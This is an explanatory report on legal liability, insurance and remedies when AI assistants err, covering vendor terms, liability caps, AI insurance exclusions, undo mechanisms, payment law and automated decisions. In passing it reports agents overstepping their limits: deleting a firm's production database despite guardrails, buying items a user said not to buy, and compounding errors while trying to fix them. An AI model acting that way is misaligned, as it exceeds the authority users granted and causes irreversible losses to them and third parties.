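Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and must warn their own users to check factual claims. A vendor can use a duty like this as a defence to a contract claim and as evidence that a careless customer was partly at fault. The duty makes sense for a draft letter but much less sense for a deletion that takes nine seconds, because the customer has nothing to review until the data has gone.

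Vendors also disclaim any promise that the product works well. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide their services "as is". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reports on a disclaimer that Copilot is for entertainment, which Microsoft has said it will change. A court would probably not give that disclaimer much weight, because Microsoft sells Copilot for office work.

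An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. OpenAI's indemnity excludes beta services and cases where the customer ignored its safety features or altered the output. These promises are valuable to a firm that publishes generated text, but they do not cover losses from a wrong answer or a deleted database.

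Customers often give wider indemnities than they receive. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes customers cover claims related to any application they build on its models. If Air Canada's chatbot had run on an OpenAI model under these terms and Jake Moffatt had sued OpenAI too, the airline would have had to pay for OpenAI's defence. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require even private individuals to cover claims arising from their use of Claude and from the actions it takes for them. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses.

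Vendors also restrict what customers may use an assistant for. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, forbid using output about a person to make decisions on their credit, job or housing, and Anthropic's consumer terms forbid relying on Claude to trade securities. If a customer breaks such a restriction and loses money, the vendor can blame the loss on misuse. Under OpenAI's business agreement, a customer that breaks the restrictions also loses its own protection against claims for indirect losses.

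### A $300,000 loss and a $480 cap

Suppose an agent causes a small firm to lose $300,000. The firm pays $40 a month for the agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to twelve months' fees. Even if the firm proves its whole case, it can recover at most $480 from the vendor (12 × $40), or 0.16% of the loss.

Several vendors use caps of this kind, though the period varies.

| Terms | Most the vendor will pay | At $40 a month |
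|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual users | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $480 |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 version) | 12 months' payments | $480 |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | $480 |
| Anthropic, individual users | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Cursor, standard terms | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |

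Some liability caps are flat amounts unrelated to fees. Shops that supply product listings under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for example, accept a limit of $1,000.

The firm might not get even $480, because the terms also exclude whole categories of loss. Suppose $250,000 of the $300,000 is lost revenue and $50,000 is the cost of rebuilding the data. Anthropic's business terms exclude lost revenue and lost data, so Anthropic would argue that it owes nothing. Its consumer terms also exclude direct losses.

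Vendors can argue that low caps keep customers with little at stake from paying for those who connect the agent to a live database. If one customer in 1,000 suffered a $300,000 loss each year, covering those losses in full would take $300 of each customer's $480 annual fee. A customer also knows what its data is worth and can keep a backup, so it can often prevent the loss at lower cost than the vendor. This is a good reason to cap losses that a backup would have prevented, but a poor one when the vendor's own safeguard fails, because customers cannot repair the safeguard and, under a low cap, the vendor risks only a few months' fees by neglecting it.

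### Where the clauses stop working

The law limits these clauses, most strictly when the customer is a consumer. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it significantly unbalances the contract against them. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents traders from excluding their duties to supply paid digital content of satisfactory quality and to perform services with reasonable care. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate terms for European consumers, and their general terms apply the caps only as far as local law allows.

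Small businesses get less help, though in England the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts strike out an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, and the council lost about £1.3 million. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability, partly because the supplier had much more bargaining power and £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because two experienced businesses had negotiated with fairly equal bargaining power.

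A firm that clicks "I agree" on a $40 subscription looks more like the council. However, it may not be able to use the English rule, because Anthropic's business terms put UK customers under Irish law. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and rarely let a supplier exclude liability for the typical losses from breaching its central duties.

American courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for most of their US customers, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That rule seldom helps with ordinary errors, because they are unintentional. OpenAI's business agreement also lifts its cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), but a customer would have to prove it.

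A contract binds only the parties to it. The rental firms never agreed to Cursor's liability cap, so they could claim their full loss if they could establish that Cursor owed them a duty of care. Most outsiders would fail to establish this, because courts are reluctant to recognize a duty of care for purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty tool would have a much better claim, and the vendor's contract with the hospital would not reduce it.

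The deployer is in the worst position because it answers to its customers for what its assistant does. If a customer wins $300,000 from a firm that uses Cursor on standard terms, the firm can recover $240 from Cursor and must pay the other $299,760 itself. The firm could cap its liability to its own customers, but the cap may not be enforceable if they are consumers.

### Negotiated terms

Large customers do not have to accept the published terms. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it typically uses custom contracts with partners of Cursor's size. It was ending its supply of models to Cursor and gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks. Such a contract can also determine how long a customer has to replace a model it depends on.

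A business with bargaining power will usually ask for a liability cap of several times its annual fees, or a separate, higher cap for lost data. It may also ask for an indemnity against claims by outsiders when the agent exceeds its permissions. Vendors resist the indemnity because the customer decides what the agent can access. A sensible compromise would make the vendor pay when its controls fail and the customer pay when it granted too much access, though the PocketOS dispute suggests that they would argue about which had happened.

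Customers may find it easier to get a promise that the product will work as its documentation describes. OpenAI's business agreement contains one, but Cursor's standard terms disclaim all warranties. With such a promise, PocketOS could have argued that the failure of the advertised guardrails was a breach of contract, although it would still have needed a higher liability cap to recover much. According to March 2025 figures that the website State of AI credits to the contract-data firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, 17% of AI contracts contained this kind of warranty and 88% of vendors capped their own liability.

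Even powerful customers start from the vendor's draft. OpenAI's (2026) agreement for US government buyers repeats the clauses on accounts and users from its public agreement almost word for word. But federal agencies have at least one protection that a small company lacks, because they cannot lawfully give open-ended indemnities.

### Assistants that delegate to other assistants

Contracts become harder to rely on when one assistant passes part of a task to another. Suppose an importer's assistant asks a freight company's assistant to ship some goods, which then gives the customs forms to a broker's assistant. The broker's assistant fills them in wrongly, and the importer loses $300,000.

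*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that liability should follow the contracts back up the chain. The importer has no contract with the broker, so it would claim from the freight company, which could not excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The freight company would then claim from the broker.

This works only if each contract passes on the whole loss. If the freight company has capped its liability at $50,000 and the broker has capped its own at $480, the importer bears $250,000, the freight company bears $49,520, and the broker, whose assistant made the mistake, bears $480. The importer may not have known that the broker was involved.

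To deal with long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance where an assistant, before passing a task on, must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a trade. In the example, the freight company would have to accept liability for the whole $300,000 on the customs forms or ask the importer before involving the broker. If the freight company accepted liability, the importer would have one company to sue, and the freight company would have a strong reason to choose a careful broker.

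A promise to accept liability is worth only what the company behind the assistant can pay. The bigger weakness is that the operator can choose between asking the human and accepting the liability. Asking costs almost nothing and accepting $300,000 of risk costs a lot, so most operators would ask every time. Once the importer has approved, the freight company will argue that the importer took the risk. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, and that a person without real control may be in the chain "merely to absorb liability".

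Under another proposal, an assistant's operator would deposit money before the work starts and lose it if a challenge succeeds. The customer would have to object within a set period, after which a newly discovered error would lower the assistant's reputation score but release no money. This time limit would work better for a shipment that never arrives than for a tax mistake discovered two years later. All of this is still a design, and its effect will depend on whether companies agree to such contracts.

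### Which policies respond to an ordinary error

A firm that cannot pass the loss to its vendor may be able to claim on its insurance. Three kinds of business insurance matter most.

Errors-and-omissions insurance, which British firms call professional indemnity, pays when a client claims that the firm's services caused them a loss. It suits an accountant whose AI assistant miscalculates a client's tax, and a version for technology companies could cover the rental firms' claims against PocketOS. These policies often exclude refunds of the firm's own fees, so a firm would probably have to pay for a refund like Deloitte's itself.

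Cyber insurance can pay for restoring data, income lost while systems are down, and claims after a data breach. Some policies cover only security breaches, while others also cover accidental failures of the firm's own systems. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token and nobody broke in, so an insurer could refuse to pay under a policy that covers only breaches. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI, such as the failure of a logistics platform.

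General liability insurance covers injury to people, damage to property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. It provides little cover for most office errors. Standard US policies do not treat electronic data as property, so they did not cover a deleted database even long before insurers became concerned about AI.

A vendor's liability cap also limits what an insurer can recover. Suppose the firm with the $300,000 loss has a cyber policy with a $25,000 deductible. If the policy covers the loss, the insurer pays $275,000 and can then pursue the vendor in the firm's place. But the insurer has only the rights the firm had, so it can recover no more than $480. An insurer therefore has good reason to read a customer's AI contracts before setting the premium.

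Most older policies do not mention AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is of this kind. Silent cover generally favours the customer, because an insurer has to find an exclusion that fits before it can refuse a claim. But the insurer has also charged nothing for the risk, which is why many insurers now want to change the wording.

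### The exclusions of January 2026

Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes |
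|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so either CG 40 form could leave a shop without cover if its chatbot falsely called a customer a thief.

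The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of form CG 35 08, defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text and code. That covers practically every assistant built on a language model, and probably an agent that deletes files, since it works by writing commands. Courts will have to decide how closely the AI must be connected to the harm. If a builder uses an assistant to draft a safety plan, an engineer approves it and a wall collapses, injuring someone, the insurer will say that the injury arose from the AI and the builder will blame the engineer.

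Exclusions in errors-and-omissions policies, which cover financial loss, matter more for ordinary delegated work than these widely discussed forms. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies in 2025. According to Insurance Journal, it extends to a policyholder's failure to notice AI-generated content from somebody else. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, quotes another exclusion, for any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Under that wording, a consultant who used an assistant only to correct the grammar of a bad report could lose cover for the whole claim, including the cost of defending it. The firm advises policyholders to negotiate the wording.

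Errors-and-omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. A firm that accepts an AI exclusion at renewal may therefore lose cover for errors its assistant made the year before.

Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies, and Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption across most kinds of cover, though she thinks some insurers will charge more instead. She said no leading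 case had yet tested the wording.

There is even less evidence on claims. Douglas reports a 2026 Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had suffered losses linked to AI. The survey measured how many professionals knew of a loss, not how many claims insurers paid or refused.

Anat Lior, whom Douglas interviewed, doubts that exclusions will spread as they did for cyber risk, because AI is a general-purpose technology. She advises the insurer Relm, but her reasoning is persuasive. Once most employees use an assistant, a policy that excludes anything involving AI covers very little of the firm's work, so customers will not want to pay for it.

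Insurers have reason to be cautious, however, because firms that use the same model can suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $300,000. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $30 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If the firms all use the same model and a faulty update causes the loss at 5% of them, the insurer faces 500 claims totaling $150 million at once, even though most of the firms may have been careful.

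### Specialist policies and what insurers ask

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy pays out when the model performs worse than expected. For example, it could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

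Insuring against a decline in a model's performance solves a pricing problem, because the insurer can measure the model's normal error rate and charge for the risk that it gets worse. This kind of policy suits agents less well, because an agent that performs as expected will still sometimes delete the wrong file, and one such error can cost more than a thousand bad answers. A firm that buys such a policy needs to check whether it covers a single rare mistake or only a general decline.

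Before offering coverage, insurers tend to ask where a firm uses AI, what its agents can access, who approves payments and deletions, and whether it has tested its backups. Some also require logs. These questions can improve safety even if the firm never files a claim, because a firm that wants a lower premium may fix known risks, such as an access token with broad permissions stored in a shared folder.

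A firm that gives wrong answers on its insurance application can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The company agreed to give up the policy. A firm runs the same risk if it tells its insurer that a person approves every payment while its AI agent pays small invoices by itself.

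## Remedies for the person harmed

An insurance policy protects the firm that bought it and may not help a customer whose booking was lost. The customer's remedies range from an undo button to a lawsuit that takes years. The quicker remedies require little proof, but each works only for certain kinds of error.

### Undoing the action

Undoing an error is usually the best remedy, because the person harmed gets back what they lost and nobody has to prove fault. Delayed deletion hides data at once but keeps it for a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows. A rollback restores an earlier saved state. A compensating action, such as refunding a charge, offsets the original one.

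Compensating actions come from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking a long transaction into steps and preparing a compensating step for each, a pattern they called a saga. If a travel assistant books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes several agent systems that use this pattern. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes logging the agent's actions and reversing them from latest to earliest, because a language model may invent steps if it has to work out how to recover from a failure.

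These systems start reversing actions when a task fails. But in delegated work the harmful step often succeeds, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder, so a person has to notice the error while it can still be reversed. If deletions become permanent after 48 hours, a folder deleted on Friday evening is lost on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Cutting off the agent's access before starting repairs also helps. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it.

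Even a perfect backup may not be enough to undo an error. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the person or program undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In the paper's experiments, when somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging both sets of changes worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. PocketOS presumably had a similar problem when its old database was restored after a day of rebuilding bookings by hand.

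A sent email fails the third condition. Deleting the sender's copy leaves the recipient's, and a recipient who deletes theirs still knows what it said. Gmail's "undo send" works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending. A firm can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it cannot do the same for a patient's diagnosis or a planned merger. Clearing the assistant's conversation does not help either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a user can always restore an agent's memory to an earlier state, but can only partly undo what the agent has done to the outside world.

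Tools with irreversible effects seem to be common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and nearly all the rest were more pessimistic. Researchers have also paid little attention to recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that undoing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer still.

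The person harmed can seldom use these tools directly and usually has to wait, as the rental firms did, for a company that can.

### Cancelling a mistaken order

A mistaken order usually binds the buyer, but section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides a limited exception. An individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly tell the other side that they did not intend the order, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms.

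Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 while ordering from a shop's chatbot. If the chatbot places the order at once, the customer can cancel. If it first shows a summary and asks for confirmation, this right to cancel no longer applies, even if the customer did not read the summary. The right may also not apply if the customer bought information, because returning a report does not take away the benefit of having seen it.

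The rule does little for someone whose own assistant made the mistake. The Act's official commentary limits the rule to human error and treats a program's mistake as a system error. If an assistant orders ten pairs of running shoes when its user asked for one, the user made no error in dealing with the shop. If the instruction was unclear, the user made an error in dealing with the assistant, but still not with the shop.

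Another part of section 10 could be more useful to firms. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The commentary applies this to machine errors too. A firm that buys through an assistant could agree with its suppliers that every order above a certain size needs a confirmation code. If a supplier then shipped a mistaken order above that size without asking for the code, the firm would have a good argument for cancelling.

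If neither rule applies, the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. They generally have to show that the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. An order for ten pairs of shoes would probably not alert a shop to a mistake, though an order for a thousand might.

Consumers in the EU and the UK seldom need these arguments, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Businesses do not have this right, and it does not cover travel bookings, tickets for an event on a fixed date, or custom-made goods. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping, so an American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

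### Whether a wrong purchase is "unauthorised" in the US

If the seller refuses a refund, the buyer can ask their bank for one. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains how US law protects consumers against unauthorised payments. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, a consumer who reports such a payment within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

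These limits probably do not help when a consumer's own assistant buys the wrong thing. Under the CFPB's rule, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, for example, the consumer is fully liable for what a family member or co-worker spends, even if that person exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

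The bank has a good defense whether or not an assistant counts as such a "person". If the assistant is a tool, the consumer made the payment. If the assistant's vendor made the payment, the consumer had given the vendor access.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the position between a user and their bank as largely settled in the bank's favour, but the bankers' association calls the application of these rules uncertain. Goodwin seems right about an assistant that has permission to spend and spends badly. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a harder case, in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The commentary on family members assumes that the consumer gave some authority to make transfers, and this user had given none for this task. The bank would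 reply that the user had given the agent standing access to the account weeks earlier.

Consumers might also argue that the payment was an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error (quoted in Dickinson Bradshaw, 2026). However, a bank that paid the requested amount to the requested shop can say that it made no error.

Regulation Z limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50, but it treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An assistant with a stored card number will usually appear to have authority. Consumers can still dispute a credit card charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed.

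Banks give businesses the least protection. Goodwin explains that a business is generally bound even by an unauthorised payment order if it agreed on a reasonable security procedure with its bank and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. A firm whose assistant pays an invoice twice therefore has to ask the supplier to return the extra payment. The law usually requires people to return money paid by mistake, but they may not do so quickly. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to the cosmetics company Revlon's lenders, but sent almost $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and Citibank needed two years and an appeal to establish its right to the money.

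### Payment law in Europe

EU law bases authorisation on consent rather than access. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank, as Ashurst explains. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that the payment passed its security checks does not necessarily prove consent. A user who asked for one ticket can argue that they never consented to a second, which is a better argument than any available under Regulation E.

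Banks can weaken this argument in their contracts. Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks a payment contract can generally let a customer consent in advance to a series of payments by an agent. A customer who accepts a broad clause may have consented to any payment the agent chooses. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

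PSD2 also provides a refund for some authorised payments. If a payer agreed to a payment through the seller without knowing the exact amount, and was charged more than they could reasonably have expected, they can reclaim it within eight weeks. This rule suits hotel and car-hire bills, but it might also help someone whose assistant agreed to a surprisingly high charge. The seller's bank would object that the assistant knew the exact price when it paid.

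The Council of the EU adopted a replacement for these rules on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Its main regulation will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so PSD2 will govern these disputes until at least the spring of 2028.

The British government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that the hardest cases are those where the agent acts within a broad permission but does something the user did not reasonably expect, such as paying an invoice for disputed goods because it matches a purchase order. The firm suggests that users would not trust these services if they bore every such loss, and that the services might not be worth selling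 if providers did. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, similarly distinguishes permission to spend from permission to judge. Current payment law mostly deals with permission to spend.

### Chargebacks and signed mandates

A chargeback reverses a card payment after the sale. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. That bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, and if the banks still disagree, the card network decides. The networks' rules give cardholders more protection than US law requires, including full protection against losses from unauthorised payments.

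Cardholders will find chargebacks attractive because they cost nothing and the seller has to defend itself. But the usual grounds are that somebody else used the card, that the goods never came, or that they were not as described. A shop that received an order for two tickets and delivered two has filled the order. Goodwin warns that unhappy buyers will describe their regret as a delivery problem, and that in practice the seller bears the loss. This seems unfair to a seller that could not have known what the buyer told the assistant.

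Banks, too, may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to attach the user's permission to the payment. It uses "mandates", records with a digital signature that shows who approved them and reveals any later change. In the design Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, setting conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy something that meets them. A payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved.

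A signed mandate can settle what the user approved, but it does not determine who pays when the agent goes beyond it. It records only what somebody thought to include. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The software also has to turn an ordinary request into exact limits. If it gets them wrong and the user signs without reading, the mandate becomes evidence against the user.

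### One ticket under $200

Suppose a man in California tells his assistant to buy one concert ticket for under $200. The assistant buys two at $180 each, in a single order for $360, and the seller gives no refunds. He wanted one of the tickets, so his loss is $180.

| Route | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 | He made no error in dealing with the seller | Nothing |
| Debit card dispute | He gave the assistant access to his account | Nothing, unless the bank pays voluntarily |
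| Credit card dispute | The seller delivered what the assistant ordered | Perhaps $180, at the seller's expense |
| Claim against the assistant's vendor | The terms make him responsible for its purchases | Up to $180, if he can get past the terms |
| Selling the spare ticket | He has to find a buyer | Whatever the ticket fetches |

His position is worse because the assistant bought both tickets in a single order. Even if it had no authority for the $360 payment, he received a ticket he wanted, so the bank can say he benefited. Two separate payments of $180 would have been easier to dispute, because the second would have brought him nothing. In Dublin, he could argue that he never consented to a payment of €360 when his limit was €200, but if he recovered all of it, he would have to give up both tickets.

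A mandate would help him only if its wording ruled out the purchase. If the wording was "one ticket, total under $200", the seller's system could have refused the order, and he would have excellent evidence if it went ahead anyway. But the purchase complied if the wording was "tickets under $200 each". Liability caps make a $300,000 claim against a vendor nearly worthless, but they don't matter here because even a $240 cap exceeds his loss. Still, his best option is probably to sell the spare ticket.

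### Decisions about people

An assistant can also harm people by ranking them badly for a loan, a job or a home. Each remedy addresses a different part of the harm. Suppose a letting agency's assistant rejects a woman because it has confused her with a namesake who owed rent. She would learn about the debt from an explanation, and a correction would remove it from her record. A human review might get her the flat if it is still available, but only compensation would pay for the hotel she stayed in meanwhile.

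Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Other articles give people the right to receive meaningful information about the logic involved and to have inaccurate data corrected.

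Firms could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to. The ruling could also apply to a vendor whose assistant recommends rejecting an applicant.

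In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Such an explanation is harder to give for a language model than for a credit score, because the explanation a model generates for its output may be wrong.

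The GDPR also allows claims for compensation, including for distress. The Court of Justice has ruled that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but claimants must prove that the breach caused it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. It permits more automated decisions but keeps people's rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

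Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring. It is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a human took part. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not oblige it to change the decision. The rules for these high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027. People can hardly rely on the right before then, because it depends on a system being high-risk.

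Colorado passed the first broad US state law on decisions made with AI in 2024, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. People who receive an unfavourable decision about matters such as a job, a loan or housing will be able to ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and seek human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives the people affected no new claim for damages.

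Americans who want compensation usually have to rely on older laws, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how far those laws apply. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

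Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could be sued as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In her reasoning, the agent was the company itself, although PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes Workday's screening tool as the agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others. Such claims suit AI well because they don't require proof of intent.

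In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. These rulings do not establish that the software discriminated. The case helps only people who can connect their rejection to a protected characteristic. The woman with the indebted namesake cannot, but US law on credit reports may let her dispute the record if a screening company supplied it.

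### Why small losses go unclaimed

Complaining to the company is free, and a company that values its customers will often pay a small sum to settle. If it refuses, the next step is usually an ombudsman or a small claims court. In the UK, consumers and small businesses can complain about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but the service does not handle complaints about companies that sell AI assistants. Small claims courts hear claims against most kinds of defendant, and claimants do not need a lawyer. Jake Moffatt recovered his overpaid fare from Air Canada in a similar tribunal, about 15 months after he bought the tickets.

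Even these procedures cost too much for many losses. Let L be the loss, F the court fee, T the value of the claimant's time and p the chance of winning. If the winner recovers the fee, a claim is worth bringing only if

p × (L + F) > F + T

In California, the fee for a small claim of up to $1,500 is $30. Suppose the man with the extra ticket would spend half a day, which he values at $120, on his claim. If he has an even chance of winning, he can expect to recover $105 (0.5 × $210) but would spend $150 in fees and time, so the claim isn't worth bringing. At those odds, no claim below $270 is. If his chance were 90%, he could expect $189, and suing would be worthwhile. Unclear law therefore discourages small claims even when the claimant might well be right.

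The vendor benefits when few customers sue over small losses. If 10,000 customers each lose $180, their total loss is $1.8 million. If one in 100 sues and wins, the vendor pays $18,000 plus fees. It then has little financial reason to spend $50,000 on a check that would stop its assistant from making duplicate purchases.

Lawyers can make small claims worth pursuing by combining many of them in a class action. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2004 that without class actions there would be no suits, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". But in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 of sales tax on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court upheld a contract that required customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. The bankers' association says that most providers of online tools use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions, and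 participants at its symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims over AI agents' mistakes.

The EU relies more on consumer associations. Since 2023, its member states have had to let approved bodies sue companies for compensation on behalf of groups of consumers. An association can also ask a court to stop a practice, as Verbraucherzentrale NRW did in the case about the clinic's chatbot, but no patient received compensation from that order. Small businesses generally cannot use these consumer actions, so a rental firm that lost one Saturday's trade would have to sue alone.

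Complaining to a regulator costs nothing, and a regulator can demand documents that a customer could not obtain. A European data protection authority can order a firm to correct data or stop an automated decision, but it cannot award compensation. The US Federal Trade Commission does not resolve individual disputes, though it sometimes obtains money from a company. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the Commission said the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. In early 2025, the Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. A subscriber who had lost a case because of a badly drafted document would still have had to bring their own claim.

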